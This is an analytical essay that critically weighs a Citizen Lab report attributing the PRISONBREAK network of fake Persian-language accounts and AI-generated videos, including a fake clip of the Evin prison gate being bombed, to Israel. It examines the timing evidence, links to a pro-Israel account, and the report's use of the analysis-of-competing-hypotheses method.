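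Knowing exactly when a bomb hit the entrance would help a great deal, but Human Rights Watch gives only the start and end times of the whole attack. One video it verified of the ruined entrance went online at 3:01 p.m., almost three hours after the fake. If the bomb hit after the fake went online at 12:05:43, the operators showed the explosion before it happened, through either inside knowledge or a lucky guess. If the gate was among the first targets, they had more than 45 minutes to hear about the strike and respond.

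The delay is weak evidence against foreknowledge. A team with a finished clip could have posted it at 11:20, when few others were covering the story. It might have waited to get approval or to confirm that a bomb had hit the gate, but a gap of 49 minutes is also about what one would expect from people who heard the news and then made a video.

PRISONBREAK also may not have been the first to publish the clip. According to Taouk and Hair, GetReal traced the earliest version it could find to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", which posted it with the words "Now is the time to help the prisoners". Taouk and Hair do not give the time of that post. Linvill also told The New York Times in July that the video appeared on X and Telegram before spreading through the coordinated network. If the Telegram post came before 12:05:43, KarNiloufar may have copied it. The people behind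 PRISONBREAK could also have run the channel, whose caption closely resembles the network's later appeals, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

An Israeli official could also have told the operators about the target at 11:20, after the bombing had begun, and they would still have had 45 minutes to make the clip. Israel would then be responsible for the clip even though the operators had no foreknowledge of the strike. A team with no inside source might also have prepared a video of Evin's gate in case Israel attacked such an obvious symbol.

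Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group could conceivably have made the content quickly and without notice, but they judge advance knowledge more likely. In their conclusions, they call it "highly unlikely" that an outsider without such knowledge could have prepared and posted the material in so short a time. This stronger claim is hard to justify because they don't estimate how long the work would have taken. The more cautious one is reasonable, because a team that knew the plan would have found it easier to prepare and post the material in time.

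### The second video

The researchers also rely on the video that KarNiloufar posted at 13:05, which called on Iranians to go to the prison and free the inmates. It combines AI-generated pictures with apparently real footage of security officers abusing detainees. It was the only appeal to reach a sizeable audience, with 46,000 views, and other accounts in the network reshared it several times. Judging by the post's ID, the account moharezjavan shared one of KarNiloufar's Evin videos in the Iranian Youth Union group on X at 13:24.

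Fittarelli and colleagues say that the video looks professionally edited and appeared within an hour after the bombing ended. They say this "further strongly suggests" that the operators knew about the attack beforehand. An edited montage is better evidence of preparation than a six-second clip, because someone has to find the footage, choose the order and fit it to a message.

But the operators could have begun work as soon as they learned of the attack, rather than after the bombing ended. That gave them an hour and 48 minutes from the first strike, or 73 minutes from their own first post. A competent editor can make a short political video in that time, especially from material already collected. A network seeking the fall of the Islamic Republic would have good reason to keep footage of prison abuse, and it could have added the call to free the inmates at the last moment.

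The footage in the montage could help narrow down when the operators made it. If it included pictures of the damage, they must have finished it after those pictures became available. If everything except the caption predated the war, they could have prepared it weeks earlier for some other purpose. Fittarelli and colleagues do not list the footage or say where each piece came from, so readers cannot tell how much work the operators did that morning.

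The written appeals began 18 minutes after the last strike, and some assured people that the area was safe. Nobody outside the Israeli military could have been sure of that, so the timing is consistent with a team that knew the attack was over. It is equally consistent with people who had noticed that the explosions had stopped, or who did not much care whether their followers were in danger. One post said "the attack will end now" when it had already ended, and someone in direct contact with the military would probably have known that.

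### Comparison with other strikes

Evin is the only attack for which the researchers give a minute-by-minute comparison. They describe the network's posts of 13 June as simultaneous with the first Israeli bombing, which began early that morning. The three posts from that day that they link to were published at 12:17, 13:45 and 16:39 Tehran time, several hours after the first strikes. Some of the nine or more posts the researchers counted may have been earlier, but anyone following the news could have written these three.

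The researchers first noticed the network because its accounts had interacted with the Evin video, which adds to the problem. Many groups were posting about the war, and Israel struck a large number of targets in 12 days. Some of those groups would probably react very quickly to some of the strikes by chance, and investigators were most likely to notice a group that did so with a convincing fake.

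Clemson's bulk data on X would allow a fairer test for foreknowledge. The researchers could list the main Israeli strikes of the war, measure how long the network took to publish its first post and first video about each, and do the same for genuine Iranian opposition accounts. If PRISONBREAK usually produced a video within an hour of a major strike, the Evin clip would be normal work for a fast team. If it was much quicker after the Evin strike than after any other, the case for foreknowledge would be considerably stronger.

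## The other evidence pointing to Israel

The Evin posts do not prove that the operators knew about the strike in advance, so the case against Israel also depends on four other pieces of evidence: a pro-Israel account that seems to work with the network, the Israeli foreign minister's use of the fake gate video, other campaigns against the Iranian government that journalists have linked to Israel, and the date the network became active.

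### The @TelAviv_Tehran account

@TelAviv_Tehran joined X in May 2025, the month before the war. Its presenter, "Sarina", is supposedly a reporter from Iran, but AI generates her appearance and speech. The account mocks Iran's leaders, depicts Iranians purely as victims of their government, and promotes closeness between them and Israelis. One video shows an animated Khamenei in hiding, and another shows him as a prisoner. Like PRISONBREAK, the account calls on Iranians to revolt, but it is open about its sympathy for Israel and its use of AI.

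Fittarelli and colleagues treat the Sarina account as separate from the PRISONBREAK network and conclude with "medium confidence" that the two are at least partly coordinated. Darren Linvill may have seen a closer connection. In June, he told CBS News that a video of an AI-generated reporter outside Evin was the "perfect example" of a coordinated network using AI. The article does not name the account, but the description fits Sarina.

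The most striking link between @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK is that some of the same accounts promoted both. One @TelAviv_Tehran post had 163 reposts, but X limits how much engagement can be viewed, so the researchers could examine only 83 of the accounts that reposted it. They judged that 70 of the 83 were purchased engagement accounts, and all 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

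An overlap of 70 out of 70 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 70 are a fair sample, at least about 95% of the paid accounts that promoted this post had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The same supplier therefore very likely served both. But Fittarelli and colleagues don't list their criteria for recognising a purchased engagement account. If one criterion was sharing PRISONBREAK posts, or if they compiled a list of such accounts by studying the network, their method would partly explain the perfect overlap.

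Two different clients could also have used the same supplier. Private firms usually sell this kind of engagement, and a firm can use the same accounts for unrelated customers. The name of one account that promoted both, Cryptogran51861, suggests an interest in cryptocurrency rather than Iran. The researchers could test this by looking at what else the 70 accounts shared. If they mostly promoted attacks on the Iranian government, one client probably paid for all of it, whereas if they also promoted coins, casinos and pop singers, the overlap would show little more than that two customers used the same supplier.

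Later in the report, the researchers describe this connection as PRISONBREAK's "explicit promotion of a pro-Israeli X account". Their section on @TelAviv_Tehran does not support that wording. It shows outside accounts promoting both that account and PRISONBREAK, but gives no example of a PRISONBREAK account reposting or recommending @TelAviv_Tehran.

### A second Evin video and five shared ones

On 23 June, @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated video of Evin Prison burning. Fittarelli and colleagues say it appeared four minutes after the network's fake video of the gate. Calculated from the post IDs, the gap was 3 minutes and 19 seconds.

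By a rough calculation, an unrelated account that posted an AI video of Evin at a random moment in the two hours after the first strike would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of posting it that close to the network's video, before or after. With ten such accounts, the chance that at least one would do so rises to about 43%. Nobody has counted how many accounts were making AI videos about Evin that day, but the war produced a great many AI fakes. The timing is therefore suggestive mainly because the same account also used the same paid promoters as the network.

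The researchers also list five videos that both @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK posted. The table shows which side was first, calculated from the post IDs.

| Video | Date of first post (UTC) | First to post | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fake bombing of Evin's gate | 23 June | PRISONBREAK | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Khamenei in a parody of the film *Downfall* | 24 June | PRISONBREAK | 13 minutes |
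| A montage of protests and executions | 25 June | @TelAviv_Tehran | 6 minutes |
| A fake billboard in Madrid about Iran's water crisis | 13 August | @TelAviv_Tehran | 18 hours 32 minutes |
| The altered "Baraye" music video | 14 August | PRISONBREAK | 2 days 22 hours |

The last row differs from the researchers' own list because a network account had already shared the song's YouTube page on 14 August, before @TelAviv_Tehran posted its copy. The researchers link to that account elsewhere in their report, but their list pairs @TelAviv_Tehran's copy with a network post from 20 August, which would put @TelAviv_Tehran first by more than three days.

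The gate video is very weak evidence of a link to Israel, because Israel's foreign minister posted it on X 81 minutes before @TelAviv_Tehran did, and anyone following the news could have copied it.

The other four are more useful because the network did not always post first, as it would have if @TelAviv_Tehran were only an admirer copying it. The changing order fits two teams drawing on a common source, or one team supplying both the network and @TelAviv_Tehran. It also fits two sets of operators who followed each other and copied what they liked, since six minutes is long enough to download a video and repost it. The captions for the Madrid billboard are also similar, which could equally come from copying or from shared instructions.

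The song is perhaps the strongest of the five pieces of evidence. So few people watched it on YouTube that an account unconnected to the network was unlikely to find it there by chance. But the network had posted the link in X Communities with more than 15,000 members, where a pro-Israel account interested in Iran might well have seen it.

Comparing the video files could help show where @TelAviv_Tehran got its copies. A clip downloaded from X and uploaded again usually loses some quality. If the account's copies of videos that the network posted first were at least as sharp as the network's, both probably received them from whoever made them. The researchers do not report such a comparison, or say whether any of the four videos had appeared earlier on Telegram or Instagram.

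Some details count against the idea that a single team ran both @TelAviv_Tehran and the network. @TelAviv_Tehran seems to have registered with a Gmail address, not the obscure email domain that about half of the network used. It opened about two years after most of the network's accounts, and Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that some of its behaviour differs too. A contractor could easily run an open project and a covert one with separate staff, but two organisations with similar politics could also be behind them, so "medium confidence" in partial coordination seems about right.

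Even proof of coordination would not identify a government, because many people outside the Israeli state promote friendship between Israel and Iran. Alimardani and Gregory write that during the war, supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran. In *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated*, the Australian fact-checker Williams (2025) examined a similar fake video of young Iranians chanting "we love Israel". Some of the Iranian opposition also wants an alliance with Israel. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, has proposed "Cyrus Accords" between the two countries.

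Some accounts with no known tie to Israel also use AI against the Iranian government. Misbar's *Scenes Do Not Show Israeli Attack on Iranian Sites* (2025) traced a fake video of missile strikes to an Instagram account devoted to such material, with the biography "Islamists and Khomeinists' Nightmare". Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Iranian government, blamed monarchists for the video. Fars has an interest in discrediting the opposition, but its explanation is plausible. A well-organised monarchist group could have run Sarina, and perhaps PRISONBREAK.

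### The foreign minister's post

Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, posted the fake gate video at 1:10 p.m. Tehran time on 23 June, 65 minutes after the network did. In his caption, which DW quotes, he said that Israel had warned Iran to stop targeting civilians. He ended with "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"), a slogan of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whom he tagged. He wrote in English and Spanish, so he seems to have been addressing foreign audiences more than Iranians.

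His ministry's Persian-language account also posted the video, with the caption "The symbol of repression is the Evin gate", according to Charter 97's *Israel Hit The Main Gate Of Iran's Prison For Political Prisoners* (2025). Charter 97 gives no time for that post. If it came before Sa'ar's, he may have got the video from his own staff.

The case for treating Sa'ar's post as evidence is that he was a senior member of the government that had carried out the bombing, and he presented the fake as real within about an hour of the covert network publishing it. He posted it about ten minutes before the defence minister confirmed the strike. Covert operators often want respectable people to repeat their material because this hides where it came from. An Israeli team that had made the clip could easily have passed it to the ministry.

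But there is no sign that Sa'ar got the video from the network. He posted it himself rather than reposting KarNiloufar's post, so X shows no link between the two accounts. By then the clip had been public for more than an hour and had also appeared on Telegram. Foreign ministry staff who work in Persian would naturally have been looking for pictures of the attack, and a dramatic clip of the prison gate blowing open would have suited them, whoever had made it.

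The quality of Sa'ar's copy slightly favours this explanation. Hany Farid found it heavily compressed, as expected of a clip that had already been shared on social media. The compression is not conclusive, because X compresses uploaded videos and the makers may have lowered the quality themselves to imitate a security camera. A cleaner copy than any in circulation would have been real evidence of a direct connection.

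Some major news organisations believed the video on Sa'ar's authority, so the usual defence of him, that they believed it too, is weaker than it looks. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran’s notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* presented the video as the moment of the strike and credited the footage to him. An editor had some reason to trust a minister whose country's air force had just bombed the prison, but Sa'ar could have asked the military whether the footage was real.

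Not every outlet relied on Sa'ar. Lokmat Times' *Israel Blows Up Evin Prison in Tehran in Latest Attack; Visuals Surface* (2025), an Indian report last updated 36 minutes after his post, still described the strike as alleged and took its details from Iranian state media. It also mentioned that "CCTV footage from the scene" was circulating. Its editors seem to have found the clip without Sa'ar's help, and his staff could also have found it on their own.

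Fittarelli and colleagues add that Sa'ar never retracted the post, although several newsrooms withdrew the clip. By late June he had good reason to know the clip was probably fake. Keeping the post online shows little concern for accuracy, but politicians often leave up false posts that suit them, and deleting it would have drawn attention to the mistake. Iranian officials did no better. According to Alimardani and Gregory, Iranian state television broadcast AI-generated images of Israeli F-35 jets supposedly shot down over Iran.

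Sa'ar's post is therefore about as likely if Israel found the clip online as if Israel made it. The post may even be weak evidence against Israel having made it, because a government trying to hide its part in a covert operation would take a risk by having its foreign minister publish the operation's best-known fake under his own name.

### Other campaigns for regime change

Fittarelli and colleagues also argue that PRISONBREAK resembles other efforts from the same period to bring down the Islamic Republic. They say those efforts have been attributed to Israeli government agencies, and they cite one press investigation, *Digital fragments unveil online campaign to flip Iranian nuclear scientists*, by Poulson and the journalist Lee Fang, published in September 2025.

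The investigation concerns online advertisements in Persian that tried to recruit Iranians to help overthrow their government. The ads mainly targeted members of the security and intelligence services, including people at nuclear sites. Google's public advertiser records show that a company owned by Desi Banks, a comedian in Atlanta, placed five sets of these ads across at least 19 countries. Banks has no known involvement in Middle Eastern politics and did not respond to the journalists. Germany is the only country where Google's records show all five sets, and Poulson thinks relatives of Iranian nuclear engineers living there were a major target.

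During the war, one of the ads sent people to the Persian recruitment form on the official website of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Another showed a baby and promised a video for parents who cared about their child's future. Clicking it opened a Google form instead, with the flags of Iran and Israel and the message that the "last days of the regime are near". That ad last ran on 7 June, six days before Israel attacked.

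The Google form directed people to a Telegram channel called Blue Message, which began posting in June 2024 and had about 2,200 subscribers. In January 2025, Blue Message released a polished two-minute film about a nuclear engineer who decides to defect to Israel for the sake of his newborn child. On 18 June, during the war, Blue Message posted on its Persian X account that potential recruits could use the Mossad's own form.

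Poulson's article is more careful about who was responsible than Citizen Lab's summary implies. It calls the campaign an "apparent" Israeli intelligence operation and describes attribution as an "ever-challenging question". Some X users suspected that Blue Message was an Iranian trap for disloyal officials.

That suspicion had a precedent. In 2024, Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, exposed fake recruitment websites linked to Iran. CyberScoop reported that people posing as Israeli recruiters had directed Persian speakers to the sites, which asked for their personal details. An Iranian intelligence officer could have made a Google form like Blue Message's, since the answers go to the form's owner.

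The links to the Mossad's real website are harder to explain as a trap. Anyone who filled in the form there would have sent their details to Israel, and Iranian investigators would have learned nothing from it. The investigators might have included a genuine link to make a fake campaign convincing, but they would then have been paying for ads that sent the best recruits to the enemy. Israel also had a use for such people. According to ProPublica, Iranians the Mossad had recruited were among the commandos who destroyed air defences in the first hours of the war. Israel was probably behind at least the ads that led to the Mossad's site.

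It is unclear how much the recruitment campaign reveals about PRISONBREAK. The campaign openly supported Israel and asked individuals to make contact in secret, while PRISONBREAK's operators pretended to be ordinary Iranians and called for a mass revolt. Nobody has published evidence that the two shared accounts, email addresses, videos or staff. Both opposed the Iranian government during the same period, but so did many Iranian exile groups.

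Two other examples are closer in method. ProPublica also reports that Israel sent a fake message summoning senior Iranian commanders to a meeting in a bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed. Israel was therefore willing to combine deception with air strikes in the same war, though this deception had a military purpose and few targets. In the second example, from the war that began in February 2026, Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he seemed to call on Iranians, in Persian, to "take to the streets" and "finish the job" of overthrowing the government. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the voice was AI-generated, since Netanyahu does not speak Persian. The video used AI to deliver much the same message as PRISONBREAK, but Netanyahu published it under his own name.

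In *Manufacturing opposition* (2026), the Egyptian researchers Zain and Mahmoud treat PRISONBREAK and Blue Message as part of a single Israeli strategy, listing them among four models of Israeli digital activity aimed at Iran. They rely on Citizen Lab's findings for PRISONBREAK and on media reports for Blue Message, so their work does not independently confirm either attribution.

They also summarise a 2023 study by Social Forensics, which examined about 213,000 Twitter accounts and found more than 3,434 inauthentic ones that used pictures of crowns to make the Iranian monarchy look popular. Social Forensics noted ties between such accounts and the Israeli foreign ministry's Persian-language account but did not claim to prove that Israel directed them. The National Iranian American Council, which the accounts had targeted, paid for the study. If its findings are sound, fake accounts calling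 for the fall of the Islamic Republic were common well before PRISONBREAK became active, and researchers already had trouble identifying who ran them.

These campaigns show that Israel had a motive to run a network like PRISONBREAK and probably made a habit of similar operations. Netanyahu's public appeals to Iranians had already made the motive clear, so the recruitment ads add fairly little to the case that Israel ran this network.

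### The January start date

Fittarelli and colleagues also list the day the network became active, 19 January 2025, as evidence. It was the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The exact date appears only in their table of evidence, where they don't explain why it would be significant. In the main text they say only that activity began in January, as regional tensions were rising.

Trump's return to office could have given either Israel or exile groups a reason to begin in January. Israel may have expected him to be more willing than Joe Biden to support an attack on Iran, and begun preparing Iranian opinion as he took office. Exile groups that hoped for a harder American policy had the same reason to begin then. But the inauguration date was known in advance, so a team preparing for his return could have started at any time after he won the election in early November.

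Other events fit the date equally well. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect in Gaza on 19 January itself, which might have freed Israeli staff for other work. Nine days later, Blue Message released its film about the engineer. So much happened in this period that almost any starting date would fall close to an event that looked meaningful afterwards.

The day of the week may be more informative than the inauguration. 19 January 2025 was a Sunday, which is the first day of the working week in Israel but a day off in Washington and most of Europe. A project that starts on a Sunday morning fits an Israeli office well, but it also fits one in Egypt, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and any date has a one in seven chance of being a Sunday.

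All of this assumes that the network started on one day. The accounts had made a few reposts before 2025, and Fittarelli and colleagues do not say how many became active on 19 January. If dozens did, someone probably gave an order, and it would make sense to ask why it came that weekend. The date would mean very little if one account posted that Sunday and the others followed over several weeks.

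## How Citizen Lab weighed Israel against other suspects

None of the evidence described so far identifies the operator by itself. Fittarelli and colleagues therefore compared how well it fitted three possible sponsors: the governments of Israel, the US and some other country. They used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts at the CIA. The PDF of their report includes the full comparison as a table of ten items, which the web version lacks.

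### How the method works

Citizen Lab's report links to the chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The book collects articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Heuer wanted to correct analysts' common habit of picking the answer they already suspect, looking for evidence that supports it, and stopping when they find some. Most evidence fits several explanations, so people can easily find support for a wrong one.

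The method has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but is not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
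4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Work down each column and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would change if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
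8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

Heuer explains the fourth step with a medical example. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it does little to show which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause a fever. Evidence that fits every hypothesis is equally unhelpful for choosing between them, however much of it there is.

The fifth step follows from the same idea. Evidence that fits a hypothesis cannot prove it, because it may fit the others too, but one item that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. Heuer calls the count of inconsistent items only a rough ranking, since some items matter more than others, and insists that the analyst must make the decision rather than read it off the table.

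### The ten items

Fittarelli and colleagues used three marks: consistent, inconsistent, and "could be consistent or inconsistent", shortened here to "either way".

| Evidence | Israel | US | Third government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prior knowledge of Israeli military actions | Consistent | Either way | Inconsistent |
| 2. Posts synchronised with Israeli military actions | Consistent | Either way | Inconsistent |
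| 3. Professional use of AI video tools | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 4. Consistent use of Persian | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 5. Open calls for an uprising | Consistent | Consistent | Either way |
| 6. Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Consistent | Either way | Inconsistent |
| 7. Activity began the day before Trump's inauguration | Consistent | Either way | Either way |
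| 8. Posting hours fit a Middle Eastern working day | Consistent | Either way | Consistent for some governments |
| 9. Resemblance to campaigns attributed to Israel | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| 10. Israel's foreign minister posted the fake Evin video | Consistent | Either way | Inconsistent |

All ten items are consistent with Israel. For the United States, three are consistent, six could go either way and one is inconsistent. For a third government, three are consistent, two could go either way and five are inconsistent. Heuer's rule ranks Israel first, the United States second and a third government last. The researchers rated the likelihood of the three explanations in the same order, as high, "medium-high" and low.

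The table gives Israel a perfect score but includes no evidence against it, which makes the score less convincing. Heuer warns that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, and he tells analysts to include evidence against the leading one. The researchers could have listed the 49 minutes between the first strike on Evin and the fake video, or the post saying that the attack "will end now" when it had already ended. Neither rules out Israel, but both are a little easier to explain if the operators had no inside source.

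### The case for and against the United States

Fittarelli and colleagues give three reasons why the United States might have run the operation. US officials could have known about Israeli plans in advance, an American agency would have had the technical skill, and the US government may have shared the goal of regime change. As evidence of that shared goal, they cite a post by President Trump supporting regime change in Iran on 22 June, the day before the Evin strike.

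That post is poor support for marking the fifth item "consistent", and "either way" would have been safer. The accounts had been calling for the fall of the Islamic Republic for months by then, and the researchers note that public American statements matched this goal only immediately before the bombing.

Citizen Lab first argues against American involvement by citing Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar, on 9 September 2025. US officials apparently did not know about the attack beforehand. If Israel kept it from Washington, it may have done the same with the Evin strike.

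The comparison is weak. Qatar hosts an American military base, and the United States had good reason to object to an attack there. In June, by contrast, the United States joined Israel's war against Iran the day before the Evin strike. Two air forces operating over the same country have practical reasons to tell each other where they will be. Some American officers may well have known about the strike beforehand, but that doesn't mean anyone told a team running fake X accounts.

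The researchers list three further points that they call "inconsistent" with an American operation: Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's use of the fake video, the network's promotion of a pro-Israel account, and posting hours that fit the Middle East. In the table, however, they mark all three "either way" for the United States, and they do not explain the difference. If the table matched the text, the United States would have four inconsistent items instead of one, close to the third government's five.

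The table's marks are easier to defend for Sa'ar's post and the pro-Israel account, since neither requires the operators to be Israeli. The posting hours are better evidence against the United States. The network became active at 6 a.m. UTC, which is 2 a.m. in Washington in summer, and its activity began to fall at 11 a.m. Washington time. An American agency could have used night shifts or staff overseas, but most other suspects would not have needed to.

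Two other facts count against an American operation, though Citizen Lab does not use them this way. If the start date in the table is right, the network became active on the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency, and an agency expecting new instructions on Iran would have had good reason to wait a day. The accounts also cast doubt on the ceasefire of 24 June, which Trump had announced, so an American team would have been undermining its own president's truce. An Israeli team would also have been undermining a truce that its government had accepted, but Israel had started the war and may have been less keen to stop.

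### The case against a third government

Fittarelli and colleagues think another government is unlikely to be responsible, for three reasons. It probably would not have known about the Evin strike beforehand. It would have had less reason to coordinate with an account promoting partnership between Israel and a future Iran. Most importantly, in their view, the network's messages closely followed Israel's escalation of the war.

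The last point does not require a connection to Israel. Any government that wanted to weaken Iran could have followed the news and posted about each new attack. Close timing would make such a government a less likely suspect only if its staff could not have reacted that quickly, and the Evin posts do not show this.

The column also combines very different countries. A Gulf state that fears Iran might want to encourage unrest there, while a distant country with no stake in the conflict would not. The researchers acknowledge the problem in a note on posting hours, where they write that the hours fit certain Middle Eastern governments but not others. They could have chosen two or three governments with a motive, a suitable time zone and Persian-speaking staff, and given each its own column. The low rating is probably right for most of the world's governments, but readers learn little from it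 about the few serious suspects.

### How much depends on a few marks

AI skill and fluent Persian are consistent with all three hypotheses, so they do not help choose between them. Heuer would have moved them to a separate list. Of the eight remaining items, only the one originally numbered ninth is inconsistent with the hypothesis that the United States was responsible.

PRISONBREAK resembles other campaigns attributed to Israel, mainly the Persian-language recruitment ads that Jack Poulson and Lee Fang investigated. This resemblance does not really conflict with American responsibility, because Israel would have had the same reasons to recruit Iranian officials if the United States had been running PRISONBREAK. The campaigns are similar only in message and timing, and the attribution of the ads to Israel is only probable.

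Heuer's sixth step asks what happens when such an item changes. The next table counts the inconsistent items under four versions of the comparison.

| Version | Israel | US | Third government |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| US marks changed to match the written reasons | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Published marks, without the parallel campaigns | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Same as the previous row, with prior knowledge and timing merged | 0 | 0 | 3 |

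A third government comes last in every version, but the order of Israel and the United States is much less stable. If the parallel campaigns are not counted, neither has any inconsistent items, and Israel leads only because it has more consistent ones, which Heuer considers far less significant. The researchers therefore make a better case against US responsibility in their written arguments, especially the one about posting hours, than in their table.

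The "either way" mark is partly responsible. It does not separate evidence that is slightly surprising under a hypothesis from evidence that is irrelevant to it, and six of the ten American marks are "either way". As a more precise alternative, Heuer suggests estimating how probable the evidence in each cell would be if the hypothesis were true. For example, the Middle Eastern posting hours might get 80% for Israel and 20% for the United States. Those figures would be guesses, but readers could see and dispute them.

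### Counting the same observation twice

The first two items in the table, prior knowledge of Israeli military actions and posts synchronised with those actions, overlap heavily. The researchers inferred the prior knowledge from the timing of the network's posts, above all the two Evin videos, and nobody observed the operators learning about a strike in advance. That timing is also the main support for the second item.

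Heuer allows analysts to list their own deductions alongside observed facts, so Citizen Lab could include prior knowledge. But counting both the timing and a conclusion drawn from it as separate evidence is a mistake.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds on an explanation by the strength of the new evidence, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

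Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with even odds that Israel ran the network, and thinks the timing of the Evin posts is four times more probable if it did:

- Starting odds: 1 to 1, or 50%
- After counting the timing once: 4 to 1, or 80%
- After counting it again as "prior knowledge": 16 to 1, or about 94%

Counting the timing twice cuts the remaining doubt from 20% to 6% without any new evidence. The error can be larger for a more sceptical person. Someone who starts with a 25% chance that Israel was responsible should reach 57% after counting the timing once, but counting it twice would raise that to 84%.

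The second item should change the odds only by what it adds once the first is known. If "prior knowledge" is only another description of the timing, it adds nothing and the odds don't change. The synchronisation item includes some separate material, such as the posts of 13 June, but this is weak evidence and should change the odds very little. If this material were 1.2 times as probable under Israeli responsibility as otherwise, the probability of Israeli responsibility would rise from 80% to about 83%.

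Fittarelli and colleagues counted marks instead of multiplying odds, but the overlap has a similar effect. A third government receives two inconsistent marks for largely the same posts. Two of its other inconsistent marks also depend at least partly on 23 June, one for Sa'ar's use of the gate video and one for coordination with @TelAviv_Tehran, which also posted about Evin that day. Only the mark for parallel campaigns is wholly separate from Evin. If the operators simply reacted quickly to the news that day, most of the case against a third government being responsible weakens together.

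### Suspects missing from the table

All three hypotheses involve a government, and the table has no column for a private group. The researchers write that a professional group could conceivably have made the Evin material quickly and without advance notice, but they misplace this point under the third-government heading. Such a group would not need to work for a government.

Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution*, an Israeli news report on the findings, raises two possibilities that are missing from the table. The network could have been run by an Iranian opposition group taking advantage of the war, or by Iranian intelligence to identify dissidents. Neither the table nor the article mentions a third possibility, a privately funded Israeli project.

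An exile group would fit much of the evidence. It would have fluent Persian speakers and an obvious reason to call for an uprising. Part of the opposition wants an alliance with Israel, which could explain the links to @TelAviv_Tehran. One video that both PRISONBREAK and that account posted ends by claiming that Iran is looking forward to "a brave, new leader", which would suit a movement promoting its own leader.

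The posting hours do not rule out an exile group either, even if it was based in Europe, where many Iranian exiles live. In summer, the network's activity began to rise at 8 a.m. Paris and Berlin time, rose sharply at 9 a.m. and began to fall at 5 p.m. These hours match an ordinary working day in Europe at least as well as in Israel, where they run from 9 or 10 a.m. to 6 p.m.

The main evidence against an exile group is the network's supposed advance knowledge of the Evin strike, which such a group probably wouldn't have had. An exile group would also have good reason to promote itself, and the researchers describe no sustained effort by the accounts to build support for a particular organisation or leader. This makes an exile group somewhat less likely than Israel, but the possibility deserved its own column at least as much as an unnamed third government did.

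A private Israeli project would be even harder to tell apart from a government one. A wealthy donor, an advocacy group or a few former intelligence officers could have hired the same kind of contractor as a ministry would. The staff would have kept the same hours, used the same tools and promoted the same pro-Israel account. Someone with military contacts might have leaked the target, though at serious legal risk. The table's first column covers a contractor only when it works for the Israeli government, which leaves this explanation untested.

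Almost all the evidence pointing to Israel fits a private Israeli group as well as it fits the government. Only prior knowledge of the strike, which remains unproven, and perhaps Sa'ar's post favour the government. Much less evidence therefore separates the Israeli state from private Israelis than the ten consistent marks suggest.

In their note on posting hours, Fittarelli and colleagues dismiss Iran as a suspect, writing that it should "be excluded as the clear target". The accounts attacked Khamenei and called for his government's overthrow, which makes an Iranian decoy seem unlikely, but a decoy would also be designed to look like an attack on the government. Heuer warns against rejecting deception just because nobody has found evidence of it, since a competent deceiver would hide that evidence.

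Iran's security services could have used the network to record who replied to its accounts or turned up at Evin, and a fake foreign campaign could have helped discredit real protesters. Suspected Iranian operators had already used fake Israeli recruitment sites to collect Persian speakers' details. The internet shutdown in June is not strong evidence against Iranian involvement, because a government can keep its own staff online while cutting off the public.

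The content of the posts makes it unlikely that the network was an Iranian decoy. The recruitment sites asked visitors for personal information, but Citizen Lab describes no PRISONBREAK post that did so. The accounts also encouraged a run on the banks and called for crowds at a bombed prison during a war that Iran was losing. An Iranian security service would have been risking real disorder to get a list of X users, many of whom live abroad or use false names. Citizen Lab should have rejected the decoy explanation for reasons like these, not because Iran was the apparent target.

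### Whether the method improves judgement

The weaknesses in Citizen Lab's table raise the broader question of whether ACH helps people reach correct conclusions at all. In an early comparison, published through the Joint Military Intelligence College in January 2000, US Air Force sergeant Robert Folker found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

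Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, summarise several small later studies with less encouraging results. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced people, who had shown less bias to begin with. Convertino and colleagues gave a collaborative version of the method to nine groups of three students and found that the bias remained, especially in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Kretz and colleagues tested 27 junior engineers and found that those who used ACH did not consistently do better than those who used two other techniques.

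Dhami and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged about 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to receive half a day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other half could work however they liked and received the training afterwards.

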